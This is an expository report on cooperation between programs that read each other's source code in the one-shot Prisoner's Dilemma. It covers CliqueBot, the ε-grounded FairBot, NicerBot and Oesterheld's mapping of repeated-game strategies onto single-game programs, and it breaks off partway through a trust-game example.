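# Cooperation between programs in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma: simulating the opponent and proving what it will do

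## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two prisoners deciding in separate cells whether to confess. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied a version in which each player submits a computer program that makes the choice, and each program can read the other's source code. Mutual cooperation can then be stable even though the players meet only once.

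This report uses the payoffs from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). Each cell lists Player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the table, defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff, and cooperating adds 3 to the other player's. Defecting therefore earns 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Because defecting earns more in both cases, it *strictly dominates* cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing their own choice alone.

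### The program game

In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action in an underlying game, here the Prisoner's Dilemma. The notation p₁(p₂) means the action that program p₁ outputs when it reads the code of p₂. Player 1's payoff is the entry in the table for the actions p₁(p₂) and p₂(p₁). A *program equilibrium* is a set of submitted programs such that no player can gain by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz (2004) defined the concept in *Program Equilibrium* and pointed out that it is just a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players' moves are programs.

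The dominance argument doesn't hold in a program game because it compares two actions while holding the opponent's action fixed. Here the opponent's program reads the player's code, so a player who swaps a cooperative program for a defecting one may also change the opponent's action. Whether that happens depends on the opponent's program. Against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, the best reply is still to defect and collect 4. Defecting is also the best reply to DefectBot, which always defects, so a pair of DefectBots is a program equilibrium with payoffs of 1 each. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium outcome, though the program game also has other equilibria.

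A program may also run forever and output nothing, and then the table has no entry to look up. Tennenholtz's programs come from a small language without loops, so they all stop. For richer languages, he requires that a program reach an action regardless of what the other players submit, and he assigns a very low payoff to anyone whose program is malformed. Oesterheld allows a default that counts a program as defecting if it never halts. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, limits the running time or the number of steps, because he had considered simulating the opponent to see what it does and noticed that two programs doing this to each other would run forever.

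### How a program can refer to its own code

Many of the programs that cooperate in this game refer to themselves in their own definitions. For example, a program whose rule is "cooperate if the opponent's code is the same as mine" needs its own code for the comparison. Some authors assume that every program can read its own code. This assumption is unnecessary, but doing without it takes a trick, because a program cannot contain a complete quotation of itself. The quotation would be as long as the whole program, and the program also needs instructions for using it.

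Howard's solution is a program that consists of a block of instructions followed by the same block in quotation marks. The instructions compare the opponent's text with the quoted block twice, checking that the text begins with the block and that the rest is the block in quotation marks. Only an exact copy of the program passes both checks. Howard printed a version in BASIC with 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines of data repeating them, and an end marker. Programmers call this technique *quining*, after *quines*, programs that print their own source code.

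The general result behind it is Kleene's second recursion theorem. Take any computable rule f(e, x) that yields an output from a program text e and an input x. The theorem guarantees a program e that, on every input x, outputs f(e, x). In other words, one may write a rule that mentions "this program" and be sure that some program follows it. The proof takes a few lines:

1. For any program p with two inputs, let s(p) be the text of the one-input program that runs p with p's own text as the first input and x as the second. Producing s(p) is a matter of pasting text together, so a computer can do it.
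2. Let q be the two-input program that, given p and x, outputs f(s(p), x).
3. Let e be s(q). On input x, program e runs q on the inputs q and x, and q outputs f(s(q), x). Since s(q) is e, this is f(e, x).

A program can recognise copies of itself by following the rule "cooperate if x equals e, otherwise defect", where x is the opponent's code and e is its own. The diagonal lemma similarly allows formulas of arithmetic to refer to themselves, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses "quining" loosely for both kinds of self-reference.

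### CliqueBot

The oldest way to achieve cooperation in this game is to use a program that recognises copies of itself. Howard called it MIRROR, Oesterheld calls it "Cooperate with Copies", and Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot, the name used here.

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code = this code: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

When both players submit the same CliqueBot, each program finds that the other's code is identical to its own, so both cooperate and each player earns 3. If one player submits any other program, the other player's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects. The deviating player then earns 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both payoffs are less than 3, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium.

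Howard also checked how CliqueBot does in a population of five CliqueBots and five DefectBots. Each program plays every other program once, with a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Each DefectBot scores 9 points. Each CliqueBot scores 13, because it gets 2 points in each of its four games against copies and 1 in each of its five games against DefectBots. With the standard payoffs, each CliqueBot would score 17.

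Several people found this program independently. Oesterheld traces it to an unpublished 1984 paper by Preston McAfee and to Howard (1988), Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004). Howard learned of McAfee's paper only as his own was going to print. He credited the setting to Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's full text) written on their foreheads. Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

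Howard's motive was philosophical. Anatol Rapoport had argued in the 1960s that a rational player facing an equally rational player in the same position should expect both to make the same decision, and should therefore cooperate. Howard found this argument strange when applied to people, since it seems to treat one person's choice as settling another's. It is straightforward for programs, because two copies of the same deterministic program do the same thing when they read the same text. To answer the objection that two copies are really a single player and that no game takes place, Howard proposed comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that two programs could differ in everything else and still cooperate. He also described a pair of programs, each of which recognises the other but not itself.

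### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Comparing texts can support outcomes other than mutual cooperation. A player's *minimax value* is the lowest payoff the other players can force on that player when the player replies as well as possible to their actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, the payoff from defecting against an opponent who always defects. A payoff profile, which lists one payoff for each player, is *feasible* if the players can produce it by some choice of actions, including random choices. Tennenholtz proved that in any finite game with any number of players, every feasible payoff profile that gives each player at least their minimax value is the outcome of some program equilibrium.

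His construction generalises CliqueBot. All players submit the same text, which lists the action each player should take and, for each player who might deviate, the punishment the others should apply. Each program compares the submitted texts and plays its assigned action if they all match. If player i's text differs, the other players' programs hold player i to the minimax value, so player i gains nothing by deviating. Results of this kind are called folk theorems in the theory of repeated games, where the threat of later punishment deters players from deviating. A single round is enough here because the programs already contain the punishment.

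In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem covers some unequal payoffs as well as equal ones. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, their expected payoffs are 1 − p + 3q and 1 − q + 3p. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 tosses a coin, the payoffs are 1.5 and 3.5. Both are above 1, so a suitable pair of programs gives these payoffs in equilibrium. No equilibrium can give a player less than 1, because a player who submits DefectBot gets at least that much against every opponent. Tennenholtz's players randomise independently, which rules out some payoffs in games where players need to match each other's moves, but none here, because each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two players.

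### Text and behaviour

If one player adds a comment to CliqueBot, a line that the computer ignores, and that program looks for its own new text, the two programs no longer match. Both defect, and each player gets 1 instead of 3. Howard described this problem using extra spaces. He said there would be many types of self-recognising program, which would cooperate within a type and defect across types "although the differences between types are minute". Reordering the rule also causes defection. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, Oesterheld gave the example of one player writing "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writing "if different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand may agree on an exact text, but players who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, are unlikely to write the same one.

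The player does worse by adding the comment but forgetting to update the quotation inside the program. The edited program still looks for the original text, so it cooperates with the original CliqueBot. The original finds that the edited program's text doesn't match and defects, so the player who added the comment gets 0. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that every self-recognising program has such a "self-sacrificing" counterpart, which can be any other program that computes exactly the same function.

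Two programs behave alike if they give the same output on every input. A program conditions on *behaviour* if it makes the same move against any two opponents that behave alike. CliqueBot conditions on *text*, because it cooperates with the original and defects against the carelessly edited version, even though the two behave alike.

One could try to patch CliqueBot by widening the set of texts it accepts. Barasz and colleagues consider a list of approved programs, but object that someone must draw up the list in advance and make sure that every program on it would cooperate back, so all the reasoning happens outside the program. Nakayama uses a rule instead. He fixes a set of instructions that have no effect, and his program accepts any opponent that differs from it only by such instructions added at the end. This handles trailing comments, but his program still rejects one written from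 scratch to do the same job.

No patch of this sort can enable a program to pick out all and only the programs that behave as it does. As Nakayama notes, this follows from Rice's theorem, a basic result of computability theory. By that theorem, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program computes a function with a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

A program could decide whether to cooperate by learning only what its opponent will do in this game. The ε-grounded FairBot usually runs the opponent's program and copies its move, while FairBot cooperates when there is a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Neither method works in every case, because a simulated opponent may never finish running and a true statement about what the opponent will do may have no proof.

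### Tests for a program

Researchers want cooperation that is more robust than CliqueBot's, but they have not turned robustness into a formal solution concept like Nash equilibrium. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who saw his work at a conference found this omission strange. One difficulty, Filan pointed out, is that the two reordered versions of CliqueBot look like the same program to a human reader but, strictly speaking, behave differently, since each cooperates with a different text. A definition of robustness based only on behaviour would therefore not require treating them the same.

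Instead of relying on a single definition, we can ask the same questions about each program. Does it cooperate with programs of its own kind, and does it still do so if one player rewrites the code? Does it halt against every opponent? What does it do against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects? Can an opponent exploit it? Barasz and colleagues call a program X *unexploitable* if there is no program Y such that X cooperates with Y while Y defects against X. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which also cooperates.

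| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against an exact copy | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| Against a rewritten copy | cooperates | defects | defects |
| Unexploitable | no | yes | yes |
| Always halts | yes | yes | yes |
| Against CooperateBot | cooperates | defects | defects |
| Against DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects |

The CooperateBot test measures missed gains, since a program that cooperates with CooperateBot earns 3 when it could have earned 4. An unexploitable program must defect against DefectBot, but the DefectBot test still adds information when programs randomise. A program that cooperates with DefectBot one time in a hundred is exploitable, but it loses only a hundredth of a point on average.

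## Running the opponent's program, and how a small random chance ends the regress

A player who wants to reward cooperation, however the opponent's program is written, could submit a plain simulator, which is a program that runs the opponent's program and then copies its move.

```
PlainSimulator(opponent):
    run opponent(this program)
    return the action it outputs
```

The plain simulator passes its own code to the opponent's program because it needs to find out what the opponent will do in this match. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot and CliqueBot.

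If one player submitted a plain simulator first and the other could read it before choosing a program, the simulator would be enough to make cooperation the better choice. The second player would earn 3 with a program that cooperates and 1 with a program that defects. Oesterheld made this point in the interview with Filan, and added that the idea fails when both players submit plain simulators at the same time.

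### Why two plain simulators never halt

Let player 1's plain simulator be A and player 2's be B. A can choose an action only by running B on A's code. The simulated B must then run A on B's code, which must run B again, and so on without end.

To prove that A never halts, suppose it halts after n steps. Those steps include a complete run of B, so B's run takes fewer than n steps. B's run includes a complete run of A on the same input, which must take fewer steps still. But A is deterministic and always takes n steps on that input, which is a contradiction.

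More basically, the two programs' rules do not determine whether they cooperate or defect. Each program's rule requires only that its action match the other's, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both meet this requirement. If the rules of the game count a program that never halts as defecting, both players get 1.

### Time limits and depth limits

An obvious fix is to stop the simulation after a fixed time and use a default action. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, contains one such program, BudgetBot. It runs the opponent's program for up to one second, copies its output if there is one, and otherwise defects.

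Two BudgetBots defect against each other. The first starts a one-second clock and runs the second, which starts its own clock and runs the first again, and so on. The outermost clock started first, so it runs out first, and the outermost program defects before the simulations inside it return an answer. A longer limit only delays the defection, because the chain of simulations has no end.

If the default is to cooperate, the two programs will cooperate, but an opponent could exploit either of them by stalling. Suppose a program simulates its opponent for T steps and cooperates if it gets no answer. It needs at least one more step to output its action, so the game must allow programs to run for more than T steps. An opponent can therefore do nothing for T + 1 steps and then defect. The simulation ends before the opponent defects, so the simulating program cooperates and gets 0, while the opponent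 gets 4. The opponent doesn't need to detect that it is being simulated, because it behaves the same way in the simulation and the real match.

One could instead limit the number of nested simulations. The level-0 program is CooperateBot, and each higher-level program runs the opponent against the program one level below and copies the opponent's move. Every chain of simulations now ends. But the opponent can read the level number in the code, so it can cooperate with level 4 and defect against level 5. The level-5 program then simulates the opponent against level 4, copies its cooperation, and the opponent earns 4 by defecting.

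The depth limit fails because the simulated opponent reads a different program from the one it plays against in the match. The plain simulator avoids this by passing its own code to the simulated opponent unchanged. A successful repair has to end the regress without altering that code.

### The ε-grounded FairBot

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that ends the regress with a random draw.

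```
ε-grounded FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run opponent(this program) and return its action
```

The player picks ε, which is usually small. The program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1. Each run draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates outright if the number is below 0.1. Player 1's run might go as follows, with A and B again standing for the two players' programs:

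1. A draws 0.62, so it runs B on A's code.
2. The simulated B draws 0.35, so it runs A on B's code.
3. The simulated A draws 0.04 and cooperates.
4. The simulated B copies this and cooperates.
5. A copies the simulated B and cooperates.

This run needed two nested simulations. Player 2's program runs separately with its own random draws, so it might cooperate at once or only after thirty nested simulations.

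Let N be the number of nested runs. N equals k when the first k draws all come out above ε and the next one falls below it, which has probability (1 − ε)^k × ε. This is a geometric distribution. To find its mean m, note that with probability 1 − ε the program starts one nested run, and that run then faces the same situation as the first. So m = (1 − ε)(1 + m), which gives

m = (1 − ε)/ε.

The mean number of nested runs is 9 at ε = 0.1 and 99 at ε = 0.01. Some chains are much longer than average. At ε = 0.1, just under 1% have at least 44 nested runs.

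The probability that a chain reaches at least k nested runs is (1 − ε)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. The program therefore halts against a copy of itself with probability 1, although an endless series of draws above ε is possible in principle.

When the chain ends, the innermost run cooperates without simulating its opponent, and every run above it copies that action, so both programs cooperate. Two ε-grounded FairBots therefore cooperate with probability 1, even though each makes random choices.

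Each level of simulation must use fresh random bits. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld models the program as deterministic code that reads a string of random bits and, for ε = 1/2ⁿ, cooperates without simulating its opponent if the first n bits are all zero. With n = 3, that happens one time in eight. If the simulated programs reused the same string, a test that failed once would fail at every level, so the regress would never end in the other seven cases.

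### What the program needs from its opponent

The ε-grounded FairBot uses the opponent's text only to run it, so extra comments, reordered instructions or a complete rewrite make no difference as long as the program acts the same way. Two players using this bot can choose different values of ε and still cooperate, because the chain of simulations ends in cooperation, which every level copies.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, see simulating the opponent as more practical than searching for proofs. A program can run an opponent whose code is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network, even though it may be impossible to prove anything useful about it.

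The ε-grounded FairBot needs an opponent that halts. Against a program that loops forever, it also runs forever, except in the fraction ε of cases where it cooperates outright. A player could guard against this by adding a time limit that defaults to defection. That default made BudgetBot fail because the regress between two BudgetBots never ends by itself, but the regress between two ε-grounded FairBots does end, usually soon. With ε = 0.1 and enough time for 100 nested runs, the regress would exceed the limit about one time in 40,000.

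### Why cooperation is the best reply

Suppose player 1 submits the ε-grounded FairBot, and player 2's program cooperates with probability x when it reads that code. The simulated copy of player 2's program reads the same code, so it also cooperates with probability x. Player 1's program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise plays the simulated move, so its probability of cooperating is ε + (1 − ε)x.

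With the standard payoffs, player 2 gets 1 by defecting and also gets 3 whenever player 1 cooperates. Player 2's expected payoff is therefore

(1 − x) + 3(ε + (1 − ε)x) = 1 + 3ε + x(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below 2/3, the factor 2 − 3ε is positive, so player 2 does best with x = 1 and earns 3. At ε = 2/3, player 2 earns 3 whatever x is. Above 2/3, player 2 earns more by defecting, because player 1's program cooperates outright so often that copying has too little effect. At ε = 0.8, for example, DefectBot earns 3.4.

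Therefore, when ε is at most 2/3, no program can earn more than 3 against the ε-grounded FairBot, and a second ε-grounded FairBot earns 3. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

The argument depends on player 2's program cooperating equally often in the simulation and in the match. A program that could read a clock or count the calls it was nested inside might cooperate in simulations and defect in the match. The formal model excludes such programs because it lets a program's action depend only on the code it reads and its random numbers.

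Programs that fail to halt need a separate rule. Cooper and colleagues compare only programs that halt against each other with probability 1. The formula also holds if endless running counts as defection. An opponent that never halts then has x = 0, and any run of the ε-grounded FairBot that simulates it never halts either, so that run also counts as defection.

### Losses against DefectBot

DefectBot never cooperates, so x = 0 and it earns 1 + 3ε. The ε-grounded FairBot earns 0 when it cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 − ε, which is ε less than it would earn by always defecting. CliqueBot produces the same payoffs.

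| ε | Mean nested runs against a copy | DefectBot earns | ε-grounded FairBot earns against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.33 |

With a smaller ε, the program loses less against DefectBot, but its simulations run longer. Against a copy, the payoff is 3 in every row, so a player who expected to meet only copies could choose a large ε and save time.

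The ε-grounded FairBot is exploitable, as its losses to DefectBot show, but those losses are limited. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability x, it scores 1 − ε + x(2 + ε) on average, and the opponent scores 4ε(1 − x) more. So no opponent can outscore it by more than 4ε on average, which is 0.04 points when ε = 0.01.

### Cooperating with CooperateBot

Against CooperateBot, the ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates, either outright or because it copies the simulated move, so it misses the extra point it would earn by defecting. Filan thought this "pretty sad" and wanted a program that defects whenever the opponent would cooperate regardless. He pointed out that such a program would have to check two things about its opponent, and that if each simulation starts two more, they can grow into a large tree.

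Oesterheld agreed that it would be good to exploit CooperateBot but wasn't sure how much failing to do so matters. A player who finds a rock with "cooperate" written on it has no reason to cooperate with it. But a CooperateBot submitted by someone who understands program games may be part of a larger strategy.

In Oesterheld's example, a player picks a program at random from a hierarchy. The first program is CooperateBot. The second cooperates if and only if the opponent cooperates with the first, the third if and only if the opponent cooperates with the second, and so on. An opponent that defects against CooperateBot gains 1 if the player picked CooperateBot, but loses 3 if the player picked the second program.

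This strategy closely matches the ε-grounded FairBot, except that the randomness is in choosing which program to submit instead of in running it. If we number the programs from 0 and the player picks program k with probability ε(1 − ε)^k, the same geometric distribution as before, each program is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before it. For every point an opponent gains in expectation by defecting against one program, it loses 3(1 − ε) points in expectation against the next. Defecting raises the opponent's expected score only if 3(1 − ε) is less than 1, which means ε must be above 2/3, the same threshold as before.

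The best response to CooperateBot therefore depends on where it came from. Filan replied that most things a program meets in the world, such as a water bottle, are not strategic players. He thought it would be a bad policy to treat such objects as if they might be part of someone's plan. Oesterheld accepted that a program, or the person writing it, has to form some belief about whether anyone would base their own action on how the program treats the bottle.

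### One program with a positive ε is enough

The plain simulator is an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0. Two plain simulators never halt when they play each other, but one can finish a game against an ε-grounded FairBot with a positive ε. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld states the equilibrium result for two values, ε₁ and ε₂, each between 0 and 2/3, and requires only that at least one be positive.

Suppose player 1 uses ε = 0.1 and player 2 submits the plain simulator. The chain of simulations alternates between the two programs, and only player 1's program can end it. Each of its draws ends the chain with probability 0.1, so the chain eventually ends with probability 1. The chains are about twice as long as before, because each failed draw now leads to two nested runs, one of each program. Player 1's run has 18 nested runs on average and player 2's has 19.

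Both players do best to cooperate. Player 1 faces the plain simulator, so its payoff is the formula with ε = 0, which is 1 + 2x. Player 2's payoff is the formula with ε = 0.1.

Each player would prefer that the other's program include the random chance of cooperating, since the plain simulator loses nothing to DefectBot. But if both leave it out, neither program halts. A player who doesn't know what the other will submit can prevent this by including it and accepting a small loss against DefectBot.

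### NicerBot and reflective oracles

Before Oesterheld's paper, Jessica Taylor had described a version of the program that doesn't run its opponent. She called it NicerBot and presented it in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's forum post *reflective oracles and superationality*. The version that does run its opponent had also come up earlier, in a 2013 online discussion about a tournament between programs.

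In computability theory, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can always answer. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Given a program, an action and a probability p, it answers whether the program outputs that action with probability greater than p. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it can give either answer if the probability is exactly p.

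The freedom to give either answer in the last case prevents paradoxes. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will itself cooperate with probability greater than 1/2, then defects if the answer is yes and cooperates if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would always defect, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always cooperate. But the oracle can answer yes or no with equal probability. The program then cooperates with probability exactly 1/2, so either answer is acceptable.

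NicerBot cooperates with probability ε. Otherwise, it cooperates with the same probability as the opponent, which it gets from the oracle. As Armstrong explains, a program can narrow down a probability by asking the oracle a series of questions with different values of p. If each question halves the range, ten questions locate the probability to within a thousandth.

There is no regress, because neither program waits for the other to finish. The oracle's answers only have to be consistent with what both programs do. Suppose two NicerBots cooperate with probabilities a and b. Their rules require

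a = ε + (1 − ε)b and b = ε + (1 − ε)a.

The first equation can be rewritten as 1 − a = (1 − ε)(1 − b), and the second as 1 − b = (1 − ε)(1 − a). Together they give 1 − a = (1 − ε)²(1 − a). If ε is positive, this is possible only when a = 1, and then b = 1 too. So two NicerBots always cooperate.

With ε = 0, the equations only require a and b to be equal, so mutual defection would be consistent, as would any shared probability between that and full cooperation. NicerBot has no endless simulation to stop, but its small chance of outright cooperation rules out every consistent outcome except full cooperation. In the ε-grounded FairBot, the same random step both ends the simulation and determines the action that the programs copy.

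Armstrong's post started from a proof by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that agents can use a reflective oracle to reason about each other and reach a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection, so Armstrong looked for programs that do better.

Armstrong's first program queries the oracle for each player's probability of cooperating. If both players would gain from both cooperating slightly more often, the program slightly raises its own probability. The oracle's answers must match the probabilities after this change, so they are consistent only when no such joint gain is left. But against DefectBot, this rule makes the program cooperate with certainty. Armstrong fixed this by having the program defect whenever its expected payoff would otherwise be less than the 1 it can guarantee itself.

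No real computer has a reflective oracle. The ε-grounded FairBot gives the same result as NicerBot when two copies meet, and it needs only a random number generator and enough time to run the opponent.

### The cost of repeated simulation

Filan objected that the back-and-forth between two ε-grounded FairBots seems wasteful. When ε is small, the average number of nested runs is close to 1/ε, and nearly all of them only call the next one. The time a proof-based program needs to cooperate with its own kind does not depend on ε.

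Oesterheld agreed, and suggested that a program could analyse the two codes before running them. If it recognised that both were of this kind, it could draw the depth N directly from the geometric distribution, take the action of the innermost run and apply the copying rule N times. For two ε-grounded FairBots, the innermost action is always cooperation and copying never changes it, so the program could cooperate without any nested runs. Compilers take similar shortcuts for certain patterns in code. If the program didn't recognise the pattern, it would simulate the opponent as usual. Filan said this amounts to checking for some proofs, and Oesterheld agreed, adding that the program would look for only a few specific kinds.

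*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an attempt to remove nested simulation by testing whether the opponent is nice and cooperating only if it is. A nice program is one that won't try to exploit an opponent it believes will cooperate. If niceness were easy to detect, nice programs could recognise each other without nested simulation.

The first test was to run the opponent against CooperateBot. The ε-grounded FairBot passes quickly. But an opponent can tell CooperateBot apart from a real player by running the program it faces with an empty input in place of an opponent. CooperateBot ignores its input and still cooperates, while the testing program crashes. An opponent that uses this trick can pass the test by cooperating with CooperateBot and then defect in the match. The author concluded that an opponent can spot any test that uses a program that ignores its opponent.

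The second test edits the opponent's code, replacing every instruction to simulate the other player with the answer "cooperate", and checks whether the edited program can still defect. After this edit, both branches of the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate, so FairBot passes.

At first, this test could also be exploited. Suppose an opponent simulates the inspecting program against DefectBot and copies the resulting move. The edit changes that move to "cooperate", so the opponent passes the test. In the match, the simulation runs unedited, the inspecting program defects against DefectBot, and the opponent defects too. The author fixed this by replacing only the instruction that runs the other player against the opponent itself. The fix would also require banning code that disguises this instruction, for example by giving the other player's program a second name.

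Even with these repairs, two inspecting programs defect against each other. Neither contains an instruction to simulate the other, so the edit changes nothing and neither can analyse the other. Extending the edit to inspections would let them recognise each other, but it would also make them accept opponents that rewrite the other player's code to defect and then inspect the result.

BudgetBot causes a different problem. The edited version has no simulation that could time out, so the test correctly classes BudgetBot as nice, and the inspecting program cooperates. But in the match, BudgetBot has to simulate the inspecting program, and BudgetBot defects if that takes more than a second.

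According to the post, BudgetBot would time out just as readily against the ε-grounded FairBot. That is too pessimistic unless ε is very small or each run is slow. At ε = 0.1, very few chains go beyond 100 nested runs, and a computer can run far more than that in a second if the programs are short. The post leaves open whether any property could rule out both exploitation and failures of recognition, and whether a program could test for it without going back to simulation.

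## Turning strategies for repeated games into programs for a single game

Tit for tat seems to need at least two rounds, because it copies the opponent's previous move. The ε-grounded FairBot plays a single game, but its chain of simulations takes the place of the earlier rounds. The innermost run corresponds to tit for tat's first round, and each run above it to a later one. Oesterheld generalised this idea to other strategies and other two-player games.

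### The ε-grounded π-bot

The construction works for any strategy π that consists of an opening move and a rule for replying to the opponent's previous action. Either part may involve chance. Cooper and colleagues call such strategies *myopic* because they ignore everything before the opponent's last action.

```
ε-grounded π-bot(opponent):
    with probability ε: play π's opening move
    otherwise: run opponent(this program) and call its action a
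               play π's reply to a
```

This program is the ε-grounded FairBot if its opening move is to cooperate and its rule is to copy. If the opening move is instead to defect, two such programs always defect against each other, because the innermost run defects and every run above it copies that move.

### The matching repeated game

Suppose two players repeat a game, stopping with probability ε after each round, so that they play 1/ε rounds on average. Oesterheld proved a correspondence between this repeated game and the single game played by ε-grounded π-bots. The bot's action corresponds to π's action in the *last* round.

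To see why, take any opponent program that halts, and let x be the probabilities with which it chooses its actions when it reads the bot's code. The bot plays its opening move with probability ε and otherwise replies to an action drawn from x. Now suppose that in the repeated game π faces a player who draws a fresh action from x in every round. With probability ε, the last round is also the first, and π plays its opening move. Otherwise π replies to an action drawn from x. The opponent's action in the last round is a separate draw from x, just as the opponent program's real action is separate from its simulated one. So the two players' actions in the single game have the same probabilities as in the last round of the repeated game.

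The payoffs then follow. The repeated game reaches round t with probability (1 − ε)^(t−1), and round t is the last with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). Summing over rounds gives

expected payoff in the last round = ε × expected total payoff.

Since the game lasts 1/ε rounds on average, the right-hand side is the average payoff per round. Against tit for tat, for example, a player who always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + 1/ε. Multiplying by ε gives 1 + 3ε, which is what DefectBot earns against the ε-grounded FairBot.

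### What the program inherits

Every opponent program corresponds to an opponent in the repeated game that draws from the same x in each round. Any guarantee that π gives against all opponents in the repeated game therefore also holds for the bot against all programs that halt. If no opponent can average more than some amount per round against π, no such program can earn more than that against the bot. If π secures its own player some minimum average, the bot secures the same minimum in the single game.

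The same goes for *exploitability*, which Oesterheld described to Filan as how much more the opponent can earn than the player using the strategy. An opponent of tit for tat can finish at most 4 points ahead, however long the game lasts, because tit for tat answers every defection with one of its own, except a defection in the last round. Multiplying this maximum lead by ε gives the limit of 4ε on any program's lead over the ε-grounded FairBot.

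A Nash equilibrium of the repeated game also gives a Nash equilibrium between the corresponding bots in the single game, provided that each player takes the same action in every round. The bots take those actions in the single game and earn the equilibrium payoffs. If player 2 switches to another program, its payoff equals the average payoff that some strategy would earn against player 1's π in the repeated game. This cannot exceed player 2's equilibrium payoff, and the same argument applies to player 1.

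For tit for tat, this gives the same upper limit on ε as before, 2/3, because a defection gains 1 point in its own round and loses 3 in the next, if there is one.

### When the players' actions vary from round to round

If the players' actions change between rounds, the two games can have different outcomes. Suppose player 1 submits the ε-grounded FairBot and player 2 submits a bot that also copies its opponent but starts by defecting. In the repeated game, player 1 cooperates only in odd rounds and player 2 only in even rounds, so exactly one of them cooperates in each round.

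As programs, they run separate chains of simulations, which usually have different lengths. With ε = 0.1, player 1's program cooperates 53% of the time and player 2's 47%. These are the same frequencies as in the last round of the repeated game, but the two actions are now independent. Both programs cooperate about a quarter of the time and both defect about another quarter.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this makes no difference to the average payoffs, because each payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two players. Player 1 averages 1.89 either way. Cooper and colleagues prove that the factor of ε holds for all games with this property, called *additively separable* utilities, even for their own more general bots. It can fail in other games. For example, if a game paid each player 1 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, these two strategies would earn nothing in the repeated game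 and about 1/2 as programs.

Player 1 could do better here with a more forgiving rule, such as a bot that cooperates 30% of the time after a simulated defection. Player 1 would then cooperate 85% of the time and player 2 77%, and player 1's average payoff would rise to 2.45. DefectBot would also gain, earning 2.11 against player 1's bot instead of 1.30. But player 2 would still do best by cooperating, because each extra percentage point of cooperation by player 2 raises player 1's cooperation by 0.63 points, and anything above a third of a point is enough to make cooperating the better choice.

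Filan had suggested either punishing an opponent who won't play their part in a good outcome or taking an action that is acceptable whatever they do. Oesterheld added the option of being slightly more cooperative than the opponent, in the hope of moving both towards a better outcome. He guessed that punishment alone would be enough to characterise the possible equilibria, but that a robust strategy would sometimes lean towards cooperation.

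### A rule that punishes in a trust game

In a trust game, player 1 receives $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the money triples to $9. Player 2 can then be fair, returning $4 and keeping $5, or greedy, keeping all $9.

| | Player 2 is fair | Player 2 is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 sends** | 4, 5 | 0, 9 |
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

When the players choose actions directly, player 2 does better by being greedy if player 1 sends any money, so player 1 keeps the $3 and player 2 gets nothing.

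Now let player 1 submit an ε-grounded π-bot that opens by sending. It replies to fairness by sending and to greed by keeping. If player 2's program is fair with probability x, player 1 sends with probability ε + (1 − ε)x. Player 2 averages 9 − 4x when money arrives, so its expected payoff is

(ε + (1 − ε)x)(9 − 4x).

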